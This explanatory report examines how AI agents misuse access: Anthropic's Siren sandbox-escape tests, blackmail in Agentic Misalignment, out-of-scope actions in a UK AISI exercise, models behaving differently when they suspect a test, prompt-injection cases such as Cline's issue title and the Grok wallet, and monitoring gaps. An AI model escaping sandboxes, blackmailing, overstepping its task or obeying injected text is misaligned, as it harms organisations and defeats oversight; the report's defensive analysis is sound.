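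Companies that sell agents have reasons to play down failures, and sometimes to publicise them. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to Information Age and RMIT's *Anthropic's Claude hacks outside companies*. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that such announcements were responsible disclosure but also "highly effective hype marketing".

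OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity across tens of millions of runs, IT Brief UK reported. If there were 20 million runs, that is one alert for every 20,000. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 50,000 tasks a year would expect two or three alerts annually. This estimate is rough because an alert isn't necessarily a misuse of access, the monitoring may miss some cases, and OpenAI's staff and systems are hardly typical.

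The rate may also change with the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. According to OpenAI, the persistence that helps such models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

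## What tests show about agents and access they were not meant to use

Researchers can use tests to measure how often an agent uses a stray credential when offered one, which people who collect incidents can't do. But researchers have to invent the test situations, which may not resemble real work.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off space on a computer where an agent is supposed to have access only to certain files, tools and network connections. Sandboxes sometimes have holes that their builders didn't anticipate. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its Claude models do when a sandbox has such a hole. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something that would help it finish the task outside the sandbox.

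*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, which are fixed so that every model faces the same ones. The bait is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service. The task does not permit the model to leave the sandbox, though the wording may add pressure, such as a deadline. The bait is part of the agent's effective access even though nobody gave it to the agent, much like the token at PocketOS.

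According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic scores three things separately: whether the model reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. An agent that lists the files in a folder beyond its sandbox has reached outside. If it copies a key from the folder and logs in with it, it has used what it found. Deciding whether the login was misaligned requires judging what the task permitted.

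Anthropic also ran a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Faisal reports its results, the 39% and 3.1% in the table, alongside those from Siren. These two figures appear to count any use of outside material, so they aren't directly comparable with Siren's rates of misaligned use.

| Model | Used outside material (separate evaluation) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
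| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | – | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last four rows covers those models as a group. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same range. The small gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means little, because on about 1,800 scenarios, chance alone could move either figure by nearly a percentage point.

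The newest models still went beyond the access they were meant to use in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios. In most of those cases they only looked, or tried to look, and didn't misuse what was there. That is an improvement in the models' conduct, but a company may also care that they looked. An agent that opens a payroll file puts the data into its working context, and perhaps into its logs and its report to the user, whatever it does next.

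### What the fall from 39% shows

The scenarios stayed the same, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% must come mainly from changes in the model. A developer can therefore greatly reduce this behaviour within one family of models. In the loss formula, training lowered q, the chance that an agent takes an action its task doesn't need, without removing any permissions.

However, part of the fall is because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 "seems to be an outlier" on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. Mythos 5.2 would probably show a smaller improvement over a more typical predecessor.

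Anthropic also doesn't fully know why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that training examples and exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries may have helped, but that other factors remain unclear. Without knowing exactly what lowered the rate, a developer can't be sure that the next model will keep it low. A company that gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 identical permissions would have faced very different risks from the two models, and its access settings would not have shown the difference.

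The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points, according to Faisal. Five of the six models reached outside less often, by 23 to 26 points, without wording that told them they had wide powers over the computer they were working on and asked for an exhaustive search with an account of where they had looked. People have good reason to write such instructions, since they want a thorough agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask.

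Anthropic also tested instructions that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, one of which told the model to stop and say so if it needed something it hadn't been given. These instructions made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. A tool for reporting a weakness cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, perhaps because it gave the agent an alternative to exploiting the weakness or giving up. When Anthropic combined both measures with an automatic check on actions before they ran, the rate fell to between 0% and 3.7%. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

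These results suggest that clear instructions can prevent most violations, even though instructions are only advisory, as Crane concluded after the PocketOS deletion. The test can't support Faisal's conclusion that plainly stated rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic deliberately left gaps in the sandbox. A sandbox without those gaps would have kept the bait out of reach in every scenario, and Anthropic itself says that the other measures don't replace configuring the sandbox properly.

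### Why 3.1% is not a rate for ordinary work

If an agent meets 50 situations like those in the evaluation, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 79% (1 − 0.969^50). At Mythos 5's 39% rate, that chance would reach 92% after only five situations.

Most tasks don't contain such a situation. An agent that summarises a meeting usually has no broken sandbox around it and no useful key just outside. To estimate a rate for real work, a company would have to multiply two numbers:

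**Violations per task = share of tasks that offer the temptation × chance that the agent gives in**

The evaluation measures how often agents commit violations when they have the opportunity, but not how often the opportunity arises. If the invented company's agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and one in 500 presents a comparable opportunity, it will meet 100 of them. A violation rate of 3.1% would mean about three violations a year, and a rate of 39% would mean 39. The one-in-500 figure is a guess, and the real figure will differ between companies. A company has some control over it, because forgotten keys in files the agent can read make these opportunities more common.

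The temptations in the evaluation also probably differ in strength from those an agent meets at work. Anthropic designed Siren's scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards that come with its products, both of which probably make the measured rate higher than customers would see. But a real agent may work for days on one problem, with instructions that give it wide authority over a machine. The effect of such instructions in Siren suggests that the rate in a workplace could be higher than in the average scenario. Anthropic says the rates describe behaviour under test conditions, not the probability of an escape in real use.

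Violations are probably not independent, because an agent that misbehaves in one situation is likely to do so again in similar ones. Suppose a tenth of companies give their agents work in which the chance of a violation is 31% per situation, and the chance at the rest is zero. The average is still 3.1%, but after 50 situations only about 10% of companies would have had a violation, and each of those would have had about 15. If companies differ in this way, the 79% estimate is too high, and the companies that do have violations will have more of them than independence implies.

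Violations may also cluster in time. An agent that has found a working key can use it again later in the same job, and a change of model can suddenly alter how every agent in a company behaves.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

In the sandbox tests, an agent has to cross a boundary to reach the bait. Agents also use more power than they need when every available tool is permitted. Yang and colleagues tested eleven models in scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough, and six of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The study covered 544 scenarios, according to Parkinson and colleagues.

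The 30% and 3.1% figures measure different things, so they don't show that agents are ten times worse at choosing tools than at respecting sandboxes. The models in Anthropic's evaluation had an obvious boundary to respect, whereas a model choosing between two permitted tools may have no reason to think that either choice is wrong. The consequences also differ. When an agent reads a customer's record with a tool that can also delete it, harm results only if the agent deletes the record by mistake or because somebody misled it.

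Parkinson and colleagues suggest why agents choose this way. The part of an agent that plans its steps usually has no information about how much authority each option would use, or about the risk of holding authority it doesn't need. The system checks permissions only when the agent acts, so an agent comparing two tools can weigh what each would do for the task but has no reason to avoid the more powerful one. That tool may even look better, since it is less likely to fail halfway through. On this account, the agent isn't seeking power for its own sake. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the planner how much each privilege should count against an option, but they present this as a research agenda and haven't yet shown how well it works.

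Rates differed widely between models, so the choice of model matters here too. An agent breaks no rule and triggers no refusal when it uses a permitted tool that is more powerful than the job requires. A company could find these cases only by comparing each tool an agent used with the least powerful one that would have done the job, and few access logs contain enough information for that.

### From invented offices to real networks

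An older test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), looked at what agents might do with ordinary office access. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies as agents that could read company email and send messages without approval. The agents had harmless business goals. In the best-known scenario, the agent learned from the mailbox that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In another, it could pass confidential documents to a competitor.

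Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of one version of the first scenario. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Access to a mailbox was enough, so the agents needed no stolen key. But the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few good alternatives and had put the compromising facts where the agent would notice them. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The models are also several generations old, so the 96% figure is little evidence of how an agent deployed now would behave.

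More recent evidence mostly concerns agents that overreach to finish their assigned task. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

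AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. The exercise concerned a simulated network, so the ability to affect real organisations was excess authority. The result can't be applied to an office, because the testers had asked the model to break into something and had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could also plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 35%. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online in the UK evaluation.

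### When the model suspects a test

All these results apply to real work only if a model behaves roughly the same way there as in a test. *Agentic Misalignment* gives a reason to doubt that it does. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Suspecting a test may not have caused the whole difference.

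cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how often test awareness affects Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether treating a situation as a test had shaped a real choice. It found that this was so in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

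If the same share applied to the 3.1% result and the model behaved perfectly in those scenarios because it suspected a test, all the violations would have come from the other 57% of scenarios. The rate among those would be 3.1% divided by 0.57, or about 5.4%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both groups. The overall 3.1% result is compatible with either case, which makes it weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

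The sandbox scenarios may also have made the model more suspicious than the audit did. If suspicion had restrained it in 90% of those scenarios, its rate in the other 10% would be 31%.

As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. It does not necessarily make a model look better, since a model that thinks the bait is part of a puzzle might take it more readily than it would at work. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes.

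Awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in Siren. Mythos 5.1 scored 35% on the internal measure of awareness and Opus 5.5 scored 36%, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least about eight times as often. The comparison is only suggestive because the awareness scores come from a different set of transcripts, but two models with such similar scores would be unlikely to differ so much if awareness explained most of the improvement.

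Records of real use avoid some of this difficulty, since a model has less reason to suspect a test when the work is real. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports finding certain unwanted actions in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and says that the model took them to get the user's job done. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, a job of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including such an action, which is closer to the sandbox results. The figure also includes only actions that Anthropic's monitoring recognised as unwanted, and an agent using a valid credential for the wrong purpose can look much like one doing its job.

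## Stealing an agent's credentials and steering the agent that holds them

The agents in the sandbox tests overreached without anyone pushing them to. An outsider can also exploit an agent's standing access in two ways. They can steal the credential and use it directly, without involving the agent, or they can influence what the agent reads so that it uses its own valid credential to do what they want.

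Suppose an attacker wants to see the customer contracts that the invoice agent can search. They might copy the agent's API key from a badly protected file and query the database from another computer. If they can't get the key, they might email the address where customers dispute invoices, wording the message so that the agent attaches a rival's contract to its reply. The database receives a valid key in both cases, but most defences against key theft would not stop the email attack.

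### How tokens get stolen

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that outsiders can steal an agent's keys and tokens when organisations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

A static token never changes, so an old copy still works. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Google's incident response firm, describes intruders in 2025 using machine credentials they had stolen in earlier break-ins. A shared token is stored in several places, any of which may leak it. Cancelling it stops every program that relies on it, so a company has a reason to delay. A poorly stored token is often one that a programmer has typed into a program's source code. Thieves who get into a code repository run automated scanners to find such tokens.

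A stolen token can also let an attacker skip the second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, that many companies require when staff log in, because the service issues the token after that check. According to Mandiant, such tokens often remain valid even after the person logs out. The firm also found integrations (connections between two companies' software) that needed very little access but held keys with broad privileges. Its example is an integration meant only to read logs, with a key that could also delete stored data.

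### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the case for Google and Mandiant. They report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a group used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August 2025, or possibly earlier, to at least 18 August. On 9 August the group also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

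Larsen said Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both descriptions may be fair, since "potentially impacted" can include organisations that lost nothing, and 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers.

The group had begun months earlier. Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted Mandiant's findings, says the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. A customer could have guarded its own passwords perfectly and still lost its data, because Salesloft held the token.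 The thieves then searched the exported records for more credentials, which Larsen and colleagues think was their main aim.

The theft did not depend on AI. The thieves did not need to talk to the chatbot, and the theft would have worked if Drift had been a plain contact form with the same tokens behind it. Credential theft threatens an ordinary service account just as much as an agent. The model's restraint offers no protection against it, because the thief chooses the actions.

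Defenders can look for signs that a credential has been stolen, and they can revoke it. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft could tell customers to treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

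A privileged program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. The weakness is much older than AI agents. For example, a payroll program might be able to open every salary file and print a payslip for whatever staff number a user types in. A clerk who has no right to see salaries could then type the director's number and get the director's payslip. The system checks whether the program is allowed to open the file, but not whether the clerk is. In ordinary software, this is a bug that a programmer can fix by adding the missing check.

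Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy through the material it reads. The invoice agent's model receives its instructions, a customer's email and the results of its last search as text. The surrounding software can label the parts, and training can teach the model to give an email less weight than an instruction from the agent's owner. But the model uses all of the text to produce its next step, and it may still treat a sentence in the email as an instruction.

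Besides email, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention web searches and tools as channels, which can return any kind of text to the model. A tool's description can also mislead an agent, and agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), treats prompt injection as a way around an organisation's permissions, in which text from an untrusted source makes the agent act with its user's authority. The review notes that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile instructions. A company that lets an agent read an inbox therefore also lets anyone who knows the address send text to the agent.

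Some of the people who write such text are criminals, and Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that they were developing tools for the purpose. Suppliers also write such text. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse, and that the company said it would stop.

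### The procurement agent and the patching agent

The Five Eyes guidance includes two invented scenarios in which agents become confused deputies. In one, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. It grants the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to avoid friction, and assesses those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An outsider then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

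The outsider need not hold the agent's credential to "inherit" its privileges, as the agencies put it. If the organisation replaced the credential, the agent would use the new one and keep reading what the compromised tool sent it. The label "low-risk" was also misleading, because it presumably reflected what the tool could do by itself, while the danger came from what the agent could do when acting on the tool's output.

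A review of the agent's permissions after launch would have limited the damage. If the agent only needed to read contracts, for example, the organisation could have removed its right to change them. But it couldn't have removed the right to approve payments, because approving them is the agent's job. A false approval is worse when other agents trust it, because an agent that schedules payments may act on the approval alone, as a junior clerk acts on a manager's signature.

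OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a disguised message on the social network X led to a transfer worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the network's chatbot. Bankr, the company behind the cryptocurrency transfer agent Bankrbot, said that the message "got grok to issue a transfer instruction", according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr's system carried out the instruction because it treated whoever controlled Grok's account as the controller of the wallet. The attacker had first sent the wallet a membership token that switched on full transfer powers, so an assessment of the wallet's permissions at launch would have missed those powers.

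In the second Five Eyes scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group sends the agent one message asking it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic entering and leaving the network, and the agent does both.

In the patching case, an insider made an open request that the agent's permissions allowed, without compromising a tool or hiding any text. This is easier to prevent than the procurement case, where the hostile text arrives through a tool rather than from a logged-in person, so there may be no requester to check. With an insider, the organisation could check whether the person asking belongs to the IT group, the same fix as in the payroll program, and could discipline the employee afterwards. Narrower permissions would also help, since installing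 patches shouldn't require deleting firewall logs.

### How an issue title exposed a publishing token

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues (problem reports) filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an issue's title could therefore contain instructions for the agent to carry out.

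The agent's permissions let it read the project's code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated job that published Cline's nightly releases, and that job had the publishing credentials. Someone who controlled the agent could use the shared storage to tamper with the release job. The agent's effective access therefore included the publishing credentials, even though its permissions did not list them.

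Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing the credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages to programmers. The exposed token stayed active, although the management page Cline checked showed no active tokens.

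On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the software from the gym case, without asking for it. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline says no malicious code was delivered and nobody took user data. The outcome was mild because of what the outsider chose to publish. They could presumably have used the same token to release something harmful.

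Cline explains how an attacker could have reached the token but doesn't trace the actual theft step by step. According to the account LWN quotes, the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt into an issue title. If so, the attacker stole the token by steering the agent. The token worked without the agent, so removing the agent didn't end the problem.

### What authentication can't show

Suppose the invoice agent requests a contract on Monday because Maria Jones in accounts asked for it, and requests another on Tuesday because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. Both requests come from the same machine and use the same account and key. They may differ only in the text that led the model to make them, and the database never receives that text. Surapani and colleagues call authentication "necessary but insufficient" for this reason. Otsuka and colleagues write that verifying what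 an agent is with a credential can't guarantee what it will do.

Stronger authentication doesn't stop an attacker from steering an agent that holds valid credentials. A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a copy, but a steered agent obtains a new one as usual. A certificate whose secret key never leaves the agent's machine would be much harder to steal, but the agent would still use it on the attacker's behalf. A token that identifies both the user and her agent would name the user even when she hadn't asked for the action. For an investigator, that might be worse than no name, because it points to the wrong person.

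To tell a legitimate request from one an attacker steered the agent into making, a system would need to determine which text prompted the request and whether its writer had any right to ask. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking, for every action, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the action came from. The system would judge both together when the agent tries to use a tool. The researchers list this kind of enforcement among the main unresolved gaps.

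### Whether better models will solve the problem

One could argue that steering is a temporary weakness of immature models. Within one model family, Anthropic's models improved greatly on the company's sandbox tests, so training might also help models resist injected instructions. Suppose an outsider sends 200 hostile emails, each with an independent 1% chance of steering the agent. The chance that at least one works is about 87%. If better training lowered the chance per email to 0.01%, the chance that at least one works would fall to about 2%.

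The sandbox results don't give either of those percentages, because nobody in those tests was writing to mislead the models. There is less evidence on how models handle deliberate deception. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* in July that four research teams had compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for web browsers, and one method poisoned an agent's memory. Agents in use in mid-2026 could therefore still be steered, but four successful attacks don't show how often attacks succeed, and developers have released newer models since.

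Even a measured rate could mislead, because attackers don't send a random sample of messages. They can try different wordings on the same model until one works, then send only that one. A model that resists 99.99% of a fixed set of test messages might still follow a message an attacker has found this way.

An agent that resists injected instructions can still be deceived by false information. An email can falsely say that a supplier's bank details have changed without instructing the agent to do anything, and a purchasing agent has to act on such messages when they are true. Training can't teach a model to tell from the wording alone whether the new details are genuine. A company can address this in its procedures rather than in the model, by requiring the agent to get confirmation from the supplier, as a careful clerk would by telephone.

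A breach at Instagram suggests that the failure may lie outside the model. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that outsiders exploited a weakness in an AI-assisted system for recovering Instagram accounts. They reportedly persuaded the support chatbot to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. The breach lasted from 17 April to 31 May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, and affected 20,225 people.

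According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to verify the email address properly. Meta has some reason to prefer this explanation to one in which its chatbot was tricked. But if Meta is right, this was a traditional confused deputy, like the payroll program, and a better-trained model would probably have handed over the same accounts.

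## Why monitoring designed for employees misreads agents

A company that can't rule out that an agent will make a mistake or be hijacked needs to notice any harm quickly. Most companies already monitor their accounts, but vendors designed much of the monitoring tools around facts about employees that aren't true of agents.

### What companies install to watch people

The table lists the usual measures, as they would apply to Maria Jones in accounts.

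| Measure | How it works | Assumption about Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Login and device checks | Software compares the place, time and device of each login with earlier ones | She has one body, a usual laptop and working hours |
| Behavioural baseline | Software learns her normal activity and flags departures from it | Her habits change slowly and resemble her colleagues' |
| Data-loss rules | Software flags or blocks suspicious transfers, such as a customer list sent to a private address | She moves data through a few familiar channels, at human speed |
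| Session recording | Software keeps a record of her screen or commands | She does little enough for somebody to review it |
| Access review | Her manager confirms every few months that she still needs each permission | Her job stays much the same between reviews |
| Insider-threat programme | Colleagues and managers report worrying behaviour | She has moods, motives and something to lose |

Microsoft's *Tutorial* for investigators who use Sentinel, its monitoring product, gives the example of a login check that reports "impossible travel" if one user signs in from New York and London within an hour. The check sometimes raises false alarms even for people, because a VPN can make a connection appear to come from another city.

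A behavioural baseline is a record of an account's normal activity. Microsoft builds its baselines from the history of the account, its peers and the whole organisation. An accounts clerk who opens an engineering folder for the first time may trigger an alert, especially if no other clerk has opened it.

Insider-threat programmes depend even more on the account holder being human. Training material from DISA, the Pentagon's information systems agency, describes deterring staff from becoming threats, partly by referring them to counselling for personal stress. *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says malicious acts are rarely spontaneous and usually follow a deliberate decision. Colleagues may therefore have time to notice that something is wrong.

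CISA revised its main insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who think agents with their own access are the more urgent gap. Most of them work for companies that sell protection against that risk. The guide leaves out software accounts, but this may reflect its scope, which also includes workplace violence and visitor screening.

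### When "m.jones" isn't Maria Jones

Suppose Jones lets an agent use her login. If the agent runs on her laptop, its logins come from her usual place and device, so the login checks don't flag them. If it runs in a data centre abroad, the same checks may report impossible travel every morning until someone sets them to ignore that location. They would then also miss a thief using her password from the same data centre.

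Otsuka and colleagues explain that human authentication ultimately relies on each person having a single identity tied to a body, which persists between sessions and is hard to clone. An agent has no such identity. Fifty simultaneous sessions on an employee's account would suggest a stolen password, but a company can legitimately run fifty copies of an invoice agent on one account.

The confusion continues after login, because the logs show "m.jones" whether Jones or the agent acted. A data-loss alert would then send the investigator to Jones, who may know nothing about the transfer. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, an analysis for the security company Intezer, writes that suspicious activity that the user didn't know about once strongly suggested that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now the investigator first has to find out whether an agent did it.

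Surveys suggest that many companies have trouble telling AI agents from humans, though vendors paid for most of these surveys. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell the two apart. The survey had 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, financed it and helped write the questions. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the wording of the survey answer as "cannot very clearly distinguish", so the 68% may include companies that can distinguish them fairly well.

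The same survey is probably more reliable on what organisations do in practice. It found that 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% use shared service accounts. Only 36% give an agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, and 12% aren't sure what identity their agents use. Many organisations do more than one of these.

Other surveys used strict criteria. Surapani and colleagues cite one in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor "across all environments", so neglecting one system would be enough to fall short. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that 26% of 300 business leaders surveyed by the security vendor Arkose Labs were "very confident" that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Both surveys measured what people believe about their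 systems. A better test would be to give staff a real log and ask them to pick out the agent's entries.

Attribution is harder still when the agent belongs to somebody else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the affected organisation has a record of the actions and network addresses, while the model's vendor has the logs that identify the customer. In one case, the AI company Hugging Face contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began reconstructing the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. This part of the problem isn't unique to agents, since human attackers are hard to trace for similar reasons.

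### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Security teams began to rely on monitoring behaviour because intruders increasingly use valid credentials. The security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, according to The Hacker News (2026). Defenders therefore look for suspicious actions, but agents now perform many of the same actions for ordinary reasons.

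Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56% of the blocks that agents triggered, counted by machine. In one case, a coding agent tried to download Python from its official website. When the security software blocked the download, the agent tried another method, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that switching methods like this used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. The company calls its study a first pass and doesn't think every such alarm is a mistake, because decrypting a browser's saved passwords is risky whoever does it.

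Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why better behavioural rules may not be enough. They call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically on a computer but differ in identity, for example because one contacts an AI model and the other an ordinary website. A rule that considers only behaviour can't distinguish the two, so if it flags the agent, it also flags the harmless twin.

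Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins. Two simple behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service a program contacts, flagged none of the harmless programs and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, and they accept that a rule using finer details of timing might separate real agents from ordinary automation.

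Checking identity as well as behaviour doesn't help when a stranger's email has steered an agent, because the agent's requests can still match its legitimate ones in both. Monitoring can tell them apart only if it also has a record of the agent's task.

### Baselines that go out of date

A behavioural baseline takes time to build. Microsoft uses between 10 days and six months of history, depending on the activity. This works for Jones, whose work in October is much like her work in September. It also works for a scripted service account, which repeats the same few steps. Microsoft already applies baselines to non-human accounts in Amazon's cloud.

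The invoice agent may search contracts one week and reconcile bank statements the next. If every new task triggers an alert, the security team will probably loosen the rule. Otherwise, the baseline of normal activity gradually widens to include the new tasks. Suppose the agent opens all 40 of the finance department's folders for an audit in March. For months afterwards, opening any of them looks normal, including the 35 it doesn't use in its everyday work.

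A model update can suddenly change an agent's behavior. Comparing the agent with its peers may not help, because if they all run on the same model, they change together and none stands out. The company could discard the old baseline after each update, but would then have little to compare the agent with for at least several days.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that because detection models are typically tuned to recognise normal behaviour, they may miss an impostor using an agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears. The agencies still recommend baselines for agents, along with other checks, including comparing an agent's current objective with the approved one and its stated intentions with its actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, notes that some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to the task. For example, deleting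 300 records is normal if an agent was told to remove duplicates, but alarming if it was told to count them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If a hypothetical company's agents perform 200,000 actions a day and its monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 200 false alarms a day, or 1,400 a week. If the agents also take one harmful action a week and the monitoring detects 90% of such actions, it raises an average of 0.9 real alarms a week, so about one alarm in 1,557 is real.

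At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 233 hours a week, or the work of six full-time analysts. They would find a real case roughly every eight days. After a month of this, they would likely start closing alarms without reading them properly.

Better detection hardly helps, since catching every harmful action would raise the share of real alarms only to one in 1,401. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For one alarm in ten to be real, the company could have only about eight false alarms a week, or one for about every 170,000 harmless actions.

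Monitoring might work better if it judged whole tasks. If each task takes 200 actions, the agents complete 7,000 tasks a week. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those tasks would raise 70 false alarms a week. If it still caught 90% of the harmful cases, about one alarm in 79 would be real. That is a large improvement, even with a false-alarm rate ten times as high. However, it requires records that show which actions belong to which task.

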